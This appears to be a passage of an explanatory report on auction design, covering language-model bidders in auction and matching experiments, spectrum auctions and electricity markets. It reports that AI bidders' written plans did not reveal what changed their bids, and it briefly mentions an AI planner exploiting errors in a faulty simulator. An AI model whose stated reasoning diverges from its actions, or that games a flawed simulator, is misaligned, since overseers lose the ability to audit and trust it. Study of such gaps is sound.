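| The results of winning and losing, set out as two paths | $3.20 | $1.29 |
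| Consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Consider what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |

The first two texts reduced errors in all four models. Their effects are statistically significant when tested individually, but not at the usual 5 per cent level after correcting for all twenty tests. Both texts include the fact that makes truthful bidding safe. The other two encourage more thought but omit that fact, and thinking about rivals made the models bid worse.

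Matching produced a similar pattern. When agents submitted full rankings, they put 4.2 per cent of school pairs in the wrong order on average. Telling them that a rejection only sends the student to her next choice cut this to 0.2 per cent. Prompting them to think one step ahead, about where the student would apply after a rejection, raised it to 7.8 per cent.

After reading that a bid decides whether you win and not what you pay, the models bid better, but none of their 600 plans repeated the point. The share of plans that correctly stated the payment rule did not rise either. The text about worst cases raised the share of plans that discussed them from 2 to 43 per cent but had no detectable effect on bids. The plans were about 70 words long, and the researchers searched them for set phrases, so a model might have used an idea without writing it down. Still, someone auditing an AI bidder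 should test its bids and not rely on what it writes about them.

The stronger models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had almost no room to improve, because their bids in the standard sealed auction differed from their values by only 3 cents on average. Many of their plans contained a proof that truthful bidding is best.

But one change of wording misled Claude Sonnet 5. The new text called the highest rival bid the "price to win" and said that anyone who bids more wins and pays that price. The auction was the same, and other researchers had proposed this wording to make its incentives clearer to people. Claude's average error rose from zero to $8.70 because it often mistook the auction for a first-price one and applied the textbook formula for that format. With three bidders, the formula gives a bid of two-thirds of one's value, which is about $8 too low for a bidder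 with an average value. Gemini's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models made no errors.

A short, accurate description therefore did not guarantee good play, even from a model that could prove the right answer when it read a different description. If many bidders use the same model, they may all make the same mistake. An auctioneer who expects AI bidders could test the exact wording of the rules on the main models before publishing it.

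### Matching markets with AI agents

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied markets with five agents on each side, such as job seekers and companies. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, either negotiated freely in ordinary language or submitted rankings to one of five mechanisms. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86 per cent of trials in every setting. When the agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, the figure was never above 60 per cent. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better, and in a few settings they reached a stable match almost every time.

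Hoshino and colleagues found that the agents told the truth far more often than people had in an earlier experiment. Only 45 to 55 per cent of the human participants ranked their options truthfully under deferred acceptance, which is strategy-proof, while 65 to 70 per cent did so under a modified version that gives applicants better matches but sometimes rewards lying. The researchers expected AI agents to exploit the modified version and lie more than people did, but the agents were more truthful than people under both rules.

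Strategy-proofness did not reliably predict the agents' behaviour either. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, yet it did not always produce more truth-telling than the modified version of deferred acceptance. When all applicants rank truthfully, top trading cycles produces a match in which no applicant can be made better off without harming another. In some settings described as job markets, fewer than half of its matches met this standard, so some agents must have misreported.

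Zhu and colleagues mostly found that models were more honest when the format or description made honesty look safer. The results for top trading cycles suggest that strategy-proofness alone may not have the same effect. One possible reason for the difference is that Hoshino and colleagues told every agent all the others' preferences, which gave the agents more to strategise about. They also switched off GPT-5.2's extended reasoning, and the model might do better with it on.

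### Stakes, collusion and the wrong population

Li's larger prizes and the medical match suggest that higher stakes do not remove mistakes. But neither is much evidence of how a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at risk would behave. Such a company can hire auction experts, who are unlikely to misunderstand a second-price rule but may look for ways around it.

The experiments also gave bidders little opportunity to collude. Participants in Berlin bid anonymously, and Zhu and colleagues' agents had separate prompts and no contact with each other. The count of remaining rivals helped honest bidders in Berlin, but outside the laboratory it could also help a bidding ring check whether a member has dropped out as agreed.

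In the auctions, the experimenters chose the participants' values, so they knew the population exactly. The experiments therefore did not test the errors a real seller makes in estimating the population, for example when setting a reserve price.

A seller who simulates bidders with language models can add another error. GPT-4o bid 82 per cent of its value on average in first-price auctions and 88 per cent in second-price auctions. If three bidders always bid those shares of values spread evenly from $0 to $49, a first-price auction would bring in about $30 and a second-price auction about $22. In theory, both should bring in about $24.50 if bidders care only about average profit. If real bidders overbid in the second-price auction, as people do in the laboratory, the auction would bring in more than $24.50, while the simulation would predict less.

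## Simplicity in spectrum auctions

Governments sell phone companies licences to use particular radio frequencies, often for 15 years or more. A licence for one region is usually worth more to a company that also holds licences for neighbouring regions, while two similar bands in the same city can replace each other. Few companies can afford to bid, and a single sale may raise billions. These conditions differ from those in laboratory auctions, where each bidder wants one prize and knows what it is worth.

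Before the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held auctions, it chose licence holders by comparing applications or by lottery. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), Congress wanted the auctions mainly to put the airwaves to efficient use and only secondarily to raise revenue. A low price is therefore not always a failure, though voters may see it as one.

### New Zealand's sealed bids

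New Zealand began selling spectrum in 1989 through sealed second-price auctions, as Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, describes. Radio Spectrum Management's *Radio Frequency Tender 2* lists what the winners of three nationwide cellular licences paid in 1990:

| Licence | Winner | Price paid |
|---|---|---|
| AMPS A | Telecom | NZ$11,158,800 |
| TACS A | BellSouth | NZ$25,200,000 |
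| TACS B | Telecom | NZ$5,000 |

Fourteen television channels for the town of Queenstown brought in NZ$6,542 between them, and three of those went for NZ$52 each.

The winner of a second-price auction pays the runner-up's bid, so no other bid for the third licence exceeded NZ$5,000. The rule's revenue therefore depends on each lot attracting at least two serious bidders. With n bidders, Hartline's guarantee is 1 − 1/n of the best possible revenue, which is zero when there is only one bidder.

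A reserve price would have helped, and setting one requires only a rough estimate of what a licence is worth. With a minimum of NZ$5 million, less than half the price of the cheaper of the other two licences, Telecom would have had to pay a thousand times as much as it did or leave the licence with the government. The New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Bids and Regulations* shows that officials in another tender that year accepted bids of NZ$2, NZ$1 and zero as valid. On one lot Telecom bid NZ$500,000 and the next bidder NZ$101,000. Under a second-price rule Telecom would owe the smaller sum, and any reader of the Gazette could see that it had been willing to pay almost five times as much.

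Selling several similar licences at once also undermines the case for truthful bids. Suppose two companies each want one licence and value it at NZ$10 million, and the government sells two identical licences in separate sealed-bid, second-price auctions. If the companies bid on different licences, both pay nothing. If they bid on the same one, the winner pays NZ$10 million and the other licence goes unsold. Each company therefore has to guess where its rival will bid, but it would not need to predict its rival's behaviour if only one item were for sale.

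The NZ$5,000 sale did not last. After court action, the government offered almost the same frequencies again in 1993, and Radio Spectrum Management's *Tender 5 Results* records that Telecom Australia paid NZ$13 million for them. Three more years of growth in mobile phones may explain part of the increase. From 1996 the government replaced its tenders with ascending auctions, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*.

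After adjusting for population, Crandall found that New Zealand's cellular prices were very similar to those in later American ascending auctions. Two well-contested licences brought in nearly all the money in 1990, so the rule could do reasonably well overall and still fail badly on one of the three licences.

### The simultaneous ascending auction

In 1994 the FCC adopted a design based on proposals by the economists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson and by Preston McAfee. Milgrom (2020), in *Auction Research Evolving*, describes its main rules:

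- The FCC offers all the licences at once, in rounds. A new bid must beat the best previous bid on that licence by a minimum amount, and everyone sees the results before the next round.
- Every licence stays open until a round passes with no new bids on any of them.
- No company may bid for more spectrum in a round than it did in the round before.

These rules let the two companies in the example above watch the prices and move to the cheaper licence without guessing. The second rule also stops anyone from winning with a last-second bid, and the third stops companies from waiting to see what others do. McAfee's version would have closed bidding on each licence separately after some rounds without a bid. Milgrom objected that this could force a company to choose between licences too early.

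Milgrom and Wilson had only months to convince officials that the auction was easy to use, completely specified and workable. Milgrom therefore had it built in Excel, with a spreadsheet for each bidder that checked bids against the rules and another for the auctioneer. The FCC's staff then recommended the design. Milgrom supplied the theory later, showing in 2000 that the licences end up with roughly the right companies if all bidders regard them as substitutes and simply bid for what they want at current prices.

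The first American auctions raised about $20 billion, twice the forecast, and Milgrom puts worldwide sales under some version of these rules at more than $300 billion. Bidding was still not simple, even though the rules were plain.

One difficulty is the exposure problem, the risk of winning only part of a package. Suppose a company needs two neighbouring licences, worth $10 million together and nothing apart. It is winning the first at $5 million when a rival pushes the second to $8 million. If it stops bidding on the second, it loses $5 million. If it buys both at these prices, it loses only $3 million, so it keeps bidding even though it would have done better to stay out of the auction.

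Milgrom thinks theorists exaggerate this risk. In 2006 he helped advise the cable company Comcast, which wanted either coverage of every major American city within a fixed budget or nothing. His team estimated rivals' budgets from the point at which their total bids stopped growing, and concluded early on that Comcast could afford the whole package. SpectrumCo, the consortium through which Comcast bid, paid nearly $1.2 billion less than other large bidders did for comparable spectrum, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Nobel Prize* (2020). As one of its tactics, SpectrumCo raised a bid by $750 million in one jump, after which the FCC changed the rules. The original rules were available to every company, but few had advisers who could exploit them so well.

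Large bidders also gain from demand reduction, which means bidding for fewer licences to keep their price down. Suppose a big company values each of two identical licences at $10 million, and a small company wants only one, which it values at $6 million. If the big company competes for both, the price of each rises to $6 million and it gains $8 million. If it bids for only one from the start, both licences sell for almost nothing and it gains about $10 million. The government loses about $12 million, and one licence goes to the company that values it less. The Academy cites laboratory work by Kagel and Levin in which bidders held back substantially more in open ascending auctions than in sealed ones. A rising price helps people bid honestly for one item, but it also makes it easier for them to see when holding back is profitable.

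Bidders can also use their bids to send messages. In early FCC auctions, some companies ended their bid on one licence with the lot number of another, to warn a rival off that second licence. A company can also retaliate by driving up the price of a licence the rival wants. Open bidding makes both tactics possible, but it also lets honest bidders see where prices are heading.

### The combinatorial clock auction

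Companies that can bid for whole packages no longer risk winning only part of one. The obvious way to run such an auction is to extend the second-price rule, so that each winner pays what its presence costs the other bidders. But that rule can fail badly when licences are worth more together. In an example from the Academy, given here in dollars, a large company values a pair of licences at $20 million and a single one at nothing. Two small companies want one licence each, worth $5 million to them. If everyone bids honestly, the large company wins the pair and pays $10 million. But if each small company instead bids $20 million for its licence, they win one each. Neither pays anything, because without it the other bidders' winning bids would still total $20 million.

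Milgrom, Lawrence Ausubel and Peter Cramton proposed a more elaborate format, the combinatorial clock auction:

1. The auctioneer announces a price for each type of licence, and every bidder names the one package it wants at those prices. The auctioneer raises the price of whatever is in excess demand, and repeats this until nothing is.
2. Bidders then submit sealed bids for other packages, within limits that depend on their earlier choices.
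3. A computer finds the most valuable combination of bids that fit together, and works out what each winner owes.

The payment formula starts from the second-price rule but ensures that the winners together pay at least as much as any rival group offered. In the example, the two small companies would have to pay $20 million between them. But with this adjustment, truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy.

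Winners can also pay very different sums for the same thing. Suppose two companies bid for two identical blocks of spectrum, with these values in millions:

| Company | One block | Both blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $12 |
| B | $10 | $18 |

Each bidder wins one block. A pays $8 million because a second block would be worth that much to B, while B pays only $2 million. If A bid $17 million for both blocks instead of $12 million, A would still win one block and pay $8 million, but B would pay $7 million. The Academy lists such malicious bids among the format's drawbacks.

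Switzerland used the format in 2012 to sell all its mobile frequencies at once. The table draws on ComCom and OFCOM's *Results of the auction of all mobile radio frequencies in Switzerland* (2012), with the minimum prices added up for each company's blocks. (The ranges arise because some blocks in the same band had different start dates and minimum prices.)

| Company | Below 1 GHz | Above 1 GHz | Minimum price, CHF | Price paid, CHF |
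|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 30 MHz | 130 MHz | 154 million | 154.7 million |
| Sunrise | 50 MHz | 110 MHz | 187–195 million | 481.7 million |
| Swisscom | 50 MHz | 205 MHz | 252–263 million | 359.8 million |

Orange and Sunrise won 160 MHz each, but Orange paid almost exactly the minimum price and Sunrise paid three times as much as Orange. Sunrise paid more partly because it got more of the low frequencies, which carry further. It is harder to explain why Sunrise paid CHF 122 million more than Swisscom. The two won the same amount in each low band. Above 1 GHz, Sunrise won more than Swisscom in only one band, by a single block with a minimum price of CHF 8.3 million, and won less in the others.

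The announcement describes the formula in words but omits the losing bids needed to calculate these sums, so readers cannot check them. Sunrise (2012) presented the result as a success, emphasising that it had secured almost 40 per cent of the low frequencies.

### Why regulators chose or dropped it

The Swiss regulator, ComCom, chose the combinatorial format so that no company would end up with a collection of frequencies it did not want. It expected the pricing rule to encourage companies to reveal what they were willing to pay. It also tried to limit complexity by setting one block aside for a separate sealed-bid sale, although nobody wanted that block. It kept the candidates' names secret until the end to hinder collusion. A slide from the press conference lists transparency as a reason for holding an auction at all. An auction is transparent compared with an official's private judgement,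 but that description fits this price formula less well.

Other countries made the same choice. *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019) reports that ten countries used the format between 2012 and 2014, raising about $20 billion. It also reports experiments in which bidders considered only a few packages picked in advance, and the auctions lost 4 to 11 per cent of the achievable value. Accepting bids on every package helps only to the extent that bidders work out what the packages are worth to them.

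In 2019 Switzerland sold its 5G frequencies in what RCR Wireless calls "a simple auction format known as a clock auction". Bidders say how many blocks of each type they want as prices rise, and all winners pay the same final price for the same type of block. Telecompaper's *Switzerland awards 5G frequencies after eight days of bidding* gives the payments as CHF 94.5 million for Salt (formerly Orange), 89.2 million for Sunrise and 195.6 million for Swisscom. Under this format, the different mix of blocks each company bought should account for most of the difference in price. ComCom credited its caps on how much each company could buy, rather than the auction format, with ensuring that all three got a wide range of frequencies.

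The FCC has also chosen a familiar auction design over a novel one. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. auction theory pioneers win Nobel economics prize* (2020) reports that when a reporter asked Milgrom for an example of a client who did not understand or trust a novel design, he said the FCC had turned down his team's proposal for selling 5G frequencies in the C-band and chosen "something more traditional". This account comes from Milgrom, whose team's proposal was rejected, and not from the FCC.

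Simpler formats have drawn complaints too. New Zealand put 1,035 lots into one multi-round auction in 2001, which took so long that the government revised the rules. The government divided the 16 lots in the next sale into separate schedules of related lots so that bidding would finish quickly, according to Scoop (2002).

### The US incentive auction

By the 2010s, phone companies wanted frequencies that American television stations already occupied. In 2016 and 2017 the FCC ran an "incentive auction" with two linked halves. It bought out some stations, moved the rest onto fewer channels, and sold the cleared frequencies to phone companies.

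To see how the buying half worked, suppose three stations in a city are worth $3 million, $5 million and $9 million to their separate owners, and there will be room for only one of them afterwards. The FCC first offers each owner $15 million, then lowers the offers step by step. When they fall below $9 million, the third owner withdraws and takes the one available channel. There is now no room for the other two stations, so their offers stop falling and those two owners each sell for about $9 million.

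An owner with one station only has to decide whether the current offer is worth more to her than the station. The auction is obviously strategy-proof for her, because the offer can never rise and she can leave whenever it drops. Milgrom and Segal (2020), who advised the FCC, explain in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* that they wanted to attract hundreds of small broadcasters. These broadcasters were unlikely to hire consultants, and the rules that determined the winners were "barely comprehensible" to them.

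The difficult part was deciding whether a station still fitted. More than a million constraints kept nearby stations off the same or neighbouring channels, or limited which channels a station could use. The FCC could lower a station's offer only after its software found it a workable channel alongside all the stations staying on the air. This took about 75,000 checks, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. If the software ran out of time, the FCC treated the station as not fitting and stopped lowering its offer.

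Owners could ignore such failures, but the failures could cost taxpayers money. If the software in the example had missed the free channel when the offers stood at $14 million, the FCC would have bought all three stations for $42 million instead of two for $18 million. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) found that a poor checker could greatly increase the auction's cost and reduce its efficiency. In simulations, the checker that Milgrom and Segal describe solved over 99 per cent of problems within two seconds.

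An extended second-price auction was not feasible because, with some 2,000 stations, a 1 per cent error in one of the totals used to set a station's price would shift that price by 20 times the value of an average station. Milgrom and Segal compared this design with the FCC's on a simulated set of 202 stations around New York, small enough to solve exactly. The stations that the FCC's method took off the air were worth 5 per cent more on average than the smallest possible loss, but the FCC paid 24 per cent less for them than in the second-price auction. Its method also needed only an hour and a half of computing time, compared with more than 90 days. Milgrom and Segal considered using bids from competitive regions to cap offers in less competitive ones, but the idea was judged too complex.

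The FCC first tried to clear 126 MHz. It lowered the target three times, until the phone companies' bids covered the costs, and ended with 84 MHz. It paid 175 stations about $10.1 billion and sold 70 MHz for $19.8 billion. Fortune's *FCC’s TV-for-Mobile Auction* (2017) reports that many analysts had forecast more and that FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly called for a "significant review" of how the rules and design had affected the results.

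Such a review is hard for outsiders to carry out. The FCC published its interference constraints and its checking software, but the law forbids it to reveal the bids. An auditor therefore cannot replay the auction to see whether an offer stopped falling because a station did not fit or because the software failed to find an answer. Because the auction works by lowering prices, a winner also never has to reveal the least she would have accepted. Milgrom and Segal count this as an advantage, partly because it lets the auctioneer conceal "politically sensitive windfalls". Published bids in New Zealand had revealed such windfalls.

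Secrecy matters most when honest bidding is no longer the best strategy, which can happen when one investor owns several stations. Before the auction, investors bought several stations in the same cities. Suppose one investor owns the $3 million and $5 million stations in the example. Honest bidding earns the investor $18 million for the two. But if the investor withdraws the $5 million station at the start, that station takes the only channel and the other offers freeze at $15 million. The investor then collects $15 million and keeps a station worth $5 million, for a total of $20 million. The FCC pays $30 million in total and takes the city's most valuable station off the air. Milgrom and Segal acknowledge that the secrecy of the bids limits what anyone can learn about how much of this happened.

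### Comparing formats without a rerun

It is hard to tell whether a different format would have done better over a whole sale, because no government has sold the same licences to the same companies twice under different rules. New Zealand resold its NZ$5,000 licence, but only after three years had passed. Switzerland changed its format between 2012 and 2019, but it also sold different frequencies. Some failures can be explained without a comparison because the rule itself shows the cause. For example, a second-price sale with one serious bidder and no reserve price will always produce a low price.

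Economists usually use a model to estimate how an auction would have gone under other rules. They assume that bidders followed the theory, infer from the bids what the licences were worth to them, and calculate how they would have bid in another format. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025) applies this kind of counterfactual analysis to Canada's sale of frequencies around 3,800 MHz. The method can go wrong in the same way as a designer's simulator. If a company held back to keep prices low, a model that treats its bids as truthful will underestimate its demand and may favour the wrong format. The simulations of the incentive auction have a similar weakness. Milgrom and Segal assumed that every station had a different owner who bid truthfully, so their estimate of the savings leaves out investors with several stations, who had the most to gain from withholding one.

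## Simplicity in electricity auctions

A wholesale electricity market sets a new price every hour or half-hour, whereas a government may sell a spectrum licence once in 15 years. In a day-ahead auction, power companies bid to supply each hour of the next day, and the operator accepts the cheapest bids until they cover expected demand.

Suppose a region has three types of power station, and many small companies own stations of each type:

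| Type | Total capacity | Running cost per megawatt-hour (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 MW | $20 |
| B | 100 MW | $40 |
| C | 100 MW | $70 |

If every company bids its running cost and demand is 250 MW, the operator accepts all the A and B stations and half the C stations. Under uniform pricing, every station that runs receives the clearing price, which is the highest accepted bid, here $70. Cramton and Stoft (2006), in *Uniform-Price Auctions in Electricity Markets*, describe uniform pricing as the common arrangement. Buyers pay $17,500 for power that costs $9,500 to produce, and the difference helps pay for building the A and B stations.

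As in a second-price auction, a small company does well to bid truthfully, so it should bid its running cost. This is only approximately true, because the company whose bid sets the price would gain by bidding slightly more.

### Guessing the clearing price

Under pay-as-bid pricing, each station receives the price it bid. If the bids stayed the same, buyers would pay only $9,500. But then no station would earn anything towards its construction costs, so companies would start bidding the clearing price they expect. Kahn, Cramton and colleagues (2001) warned of this in *Pricing in the California Power Exchange Electricity Market*, when the exchange asked whether pay-as-bid would bring down California's soaring prices.

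Suppose the owners of A stations expect high demand and ask for $65, while the owners of B stations are more cautious and ask for $50:

| Rule and bids | Buyers pay if demand is 250 MW | Buyers pay if demand is 150 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform price, bids at cost | $17,500 | $6,000 |
| Pay-as-bid, bids still at cost | $9,500 | $4,000 |
| Pay-as-bid, A asks $65 and B asks $50 | $15,000 | $8,250 |

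If both levels of demand are equally likely, buyers pay almost the same on average under uniform pricing ($11,750) as under pay-as-bid with the new bids ($11,625). But under pay-as-bid, half the A stations stand idle when demand is low while the more expensive B stations run, which wastes $1,000 an hour.

Kahn and colleagues add that pay-as-bid favours large companies, because a forecast costs as much for a company with one station as for a company with twenty. Although pay-as-bid is easy to explain to the public, it makes bids harder to choose and to audit. A bid far above running cost is a warning sign under uniform pricing, but under pay-as-bid every company has to bid above its cost.

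Neither rule removes market power. Suppose one company owns all the A and B stations and knows that demand will be 150 MW. Under uniform pricing, it can raise its bids for the B stations to $69, just below the C stations, and earn $6,350 an hour instead of $2,000. Under pay-as-bid, it can earn the same by bidding $69 for every station. But Federico and Rahman (2001), in *Bidding in an Electricity Pay-as-Bid Auction*, found that when demand is uncertain, pay-as-bid lowers a monopolist's profit and benefits consumers, though output may fall.

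The Californian panel argued mostly from theory, and the panel was commissioned by the exchange whose rule was in question. It did cite an experiment in which the US Treasury sold government debt under both rules, with no significant difference in average prices. The panel blamed California's crisis mainly on a shortage of power stations, fixed retail prices that gave customers no reason to use less, and limits on long-term contracts.

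### England and Wales change the rule

From 1990, power stations in England and Wales sold their output through the Pool, a compulsory uniform-price auction. *Why Did Electricity Prices Fall in England and Wales?* (Bower, 2002) reports that average prices rose by 40 per cent in the Pool's first four years. Nuclear and newer gas stations bid zero to make sure they ran, so the coal stations of two companies, National Power and PowerGen, usually set the price.

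In March 2001, the government and the regulator, Ofgem, replaced the Pool with the New Electricity Trading Arrangements (NETA). Companies traded through private contracts and exchanges, and each seller received the price it had agreed. The National Audit Office's *The New Electricity Trading Arrangements in England and Wales* (2003) reports that wholesale prices fell by 40 per cent between 1998, when officials proposed the reform, and October 2002. They fell by more than 20 per cent after NETA took effect.

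Competition had increased over the same period. Ofgem had pushed the two companies into giving up coal-fired power stations in 1996 and 1999, and other firms had opened many gas-fired ones. Bower related changes in day-ahead prices to each of these events and found that NETA had no statistically significant effect, apart from ending a separate payment for capacity. Plant sales, cheaper imported coal and surplus capacity explained most of the fall in prices. Prices for contracts a year ahead dropped by about 20 per cent in early 2000, shortly after the plant sales and a year before NETA began.

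Ofgem argued that prices had fallen early because companies expected the new rules (NETA). In *Why Did British Electricity Prices Fall after 1998?* (2003), Evans and Green found that the data supported two conflicting explanations. Stronger competition might have lowered prices, or companies that had been tacitly colluding might have stopped a few months before the Pool closed. Bower objects that if traders had expected NETA to lower prices, day-ahead prices should have dropped when it started, but they did not.

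Two years later, Evans and Green used a model of competition between generators to simulate prices from 1997 to 2004. The relation between simulated and actual prices did not change when the rules did, so they attributed the fall in prices to less concentrated ownership. This is good evidence against NETA having had a large effect on prices, but it does not isolate the effect of pay-as-bid pricing, because NETA also changed who scheduled the power stations.

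The reform was expensive too. The National Audit Office reports that Ofgem expected it to cost companies up to £580 million in the first five years. Bower puts the banking, legal and advisory costs of the plant sales at about £160 million.

Britain considered pay-as-bid again after gas prices rose sharply in 2022. Current±'s *REMA consultation summary* reports that the government dropped the idea because it failed the tests of least cost and investor confidence. Osborne Clarke's *Government publishes second consultation on electricity market arrangements in Great Britain* explains that a second consultation in 2024 kept a single wholesale market with a clearing price. The European Union's 2024 reform also kept the clearing price and encouraged long-term contracts to protect customers from price spikes.

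The arrangement remains unpopular because gas-fired power stations often set the price for wind and nuclear power too. In *Beyond the VAT cut*, Ruggieri-Mitchell (2026) urges the British government to break this link, pointing out that clean sources produced more than half of the country's electricity in 2025. Long-term contracts can break it for the power they cover without changing how companies bid in the auction.

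### Simple bids and multi-part bids

The bids described so far contain only a price and a quantity for each hour. Many real stations cost money to start and cannot run below a minimum output. Suppose a 100 MW station costs $3,000 to start and $40 per MWh to run. Its rival costs nothing to start and $55 per MWh to run.

| Hours of demand for 100 MW | Cost of using the first station | Cost of using its rival |
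|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,000 | $5,500 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $16,500 |

With simple hourly bids, the first station's owner has to guess how long it will run. A bid of $50 covers the start-up cost over three hours, but if the operator needs the station for only one hour, the owner loses $2,000. A bid of $70 covers the cost in a single hour, but the rival will then win even when demand lasts three hours, which wastes $1,500.

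In a multi-part bid, the owner states the start-up cost, the running cost and the technical limits separately. The operator's software finds the cheapest schedule for the whole day, so the owner does not have to predict it. But the software becomes harder for outsiders to check, and the owner can exaggerate more than one number. The operator also needs an extra payment rule, because an hourly price of $40 would not cover the $3,000.

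The Pool used bids with nine parts: three prices with matching quantities, a start-up price, a price for running without producing power, and a marker for inflexible stations. After the auction, companies could not change their prices but could still declare a station unavailable. They had good reason to use this freedom because of a formula for rewarding spare capacity:

capacity payment = chance of a shortage × (value of lost power − auction price)

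The operator calculated the chance of a shortage from the capacity that companies declared, and officials set the value of lost power at £2,000 per MWh in 1990. At an auction price of £25 per MWh, raising the chance of a shortage from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent increases the payment from about £2 to £10 per MWh. A company with many stations could therefore withdraw one and earn more from the rest. Bower reports Patrick and Wolak's finding that withdrawing capacity was more effective than bidding high and harder to detect, because each bid could stay close to cost.

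This manipulation relied on declared availability and the payment formula, so it is weak evidence against multi-part bids themselves. Bower found no evidence that the Pool's central auction was economically inferior to NETA.

Leaving the schedule to companies also caused waste. Under NETA, a company that produced less than it had promised had to buy the shortfall, often at more than £100 per MWh in the early weeks, when the day-ahead price averaged about £18. To avoid this, generators kept spare stations ready to run, and suppliers bought more power than they expected to need.

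### A capacity auction and the numbers behind it

Some operators also pay power stations to promise to be available in a later year. In a capacity auction, companies offer capacity and all winners receive the same price per megawatt per day. This rule is simple, but the operator represents demand with a curve based on its own estimates, not with customers' bids.

Suppose the operator forecasts that the region needs 100 gigawatts (GW), including a reserve, and estimates that a new plant needs $200 per megawatt per day to be worth building. It pays exactly that when companies offer 100 GW, more when they offer less, and less when they offer more. If Q is the capacity on offer, in GW, one such curve is

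price = 200 × [1 + (100 − Q)/4], for Q between 98 and 104

If existing stations offer 99 GW whatever the price, the auction pays $250. Overestimating the cost of a new plant by 20 per cent raises the price to $300, and so does overestimating the required capacity by just 1 per cent. Either mistake costs customers about $1.8 billion a year. Underestimating the cost of a new plant leaves the region short of capacity. If new plants really need $240, companies build them only when capacity falls to 99.2 GW, so the region stays 0.8 GW short. An error in one estimate affects every station's pay, much as a wrong elasticity affects all the revenue from a flat tax.

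PJM, which runs the grid for more than 67 million people in the eastern United States, uses such a curve. Its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows that the price for most of its region rose from $28.92 to $269.92 in the auction for the year starting in 2025. Part of the increase came from a new method of estimating how much PJM can rely on each power station, which reduced the capacity on offer. PJM then set a price cap and floor for four auctions in coordination with the federal regulator and the governors of all 13 states in its region, according to the American Public Power Association.

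The cap was about $325 and the floor about $175. Before the first auction under these limits, analysts at Mizuho gave up their forecast that the price would reach the cap. After modelling the demand curve again, they thought it might land anywhere between the limits, even at the floor, as S&P Global (2025) reported. All three auctions so far ended at the cap:

| Auction | Price | PJM's simulated price without limits | Reserve obtained | Target reserve |
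|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| December 2025 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| July 2026 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The cap depends on an estimate. It is $256.75 per megawatt of a station's full capacity, which PJM converts using the share of capacity it expects a reference gas plant to deliver when the system is most at risk. The three prices imply shares of 78, 77 and 79 per cent. The price changed between these auctions only because this estimate changed by one or two percentage points each time.

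In the July 2026 auction, the total bill was $16.4 billion with the price cap. In a simulation without the cap, the bill rose to $29.7 billion, but the higher price attracted only 77 MW more, compared with a shortfall of 6,831 MW. The simulation reuses the offers that companies made with the cap in place, so it doesn't show how they would have bid without it. PJM also held the auction about 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years or more, which left little time to build new plants. PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment, an effect that a simulation of one auction can't measure.

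The simulated price of $554.72 may also differ from what a market would have produced. PJM had proposed a new demand curve for this auction with a maximum of about $550, so the price probably reflects the top of a curve that officials drew rather than the cost of any plant on offer.

The demand forecast is just as important. Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. If companies build fewer data centres than PJM expects, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

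### Errors that bidders find

The Pool set more than 190,000 half-hourly prices in 11 years, so flaws in its rules showed up far sooner than flaws in a spectrum auction could. Ofgem was investigating prices by 1991. But repetition also lets companies learn to exploit flaws, and Kahn and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which participants learned to collude tacitly under both pricing rules. An unexpected price is visible at once, but a wrong estimate of what new plants cost may take years to confirm, especially if companies build few of them. The July 2026 auction attracted only 525 MW of new or expanded generation.

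Power companies look for errors in an auction rule on purpose and adapt to each repair, whereas an AI planner that searches a faulty simulator finds the designer's errors by accident. In 1994, National Power and PowerGen agreed to keep average Pool prices under a cap for two years. Bower estimates that the cap lowered the auction price by £1.79 per MWh but that capacity payments rose by £3.20. The capacity formula was short and public, but its shortness gave no protection because the companies that received the payments also controlled one of the formula's inputs.

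PJM tries to limit such control directly. It requires most existing stations to take part, and companies that hold capacity back can face an investigation. In July 2026, the whole region failed a test of whether it could secure enough capacity without a few of its suppliers, so PJM limited the prices that existing stations could bid. In August it proposed an additional auction to fill the capacity shortfall (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). One market observer quoted by Utility Dive fears that the price limits have started an "intervention doom loop", in which each correction to the auction creates the need for another.
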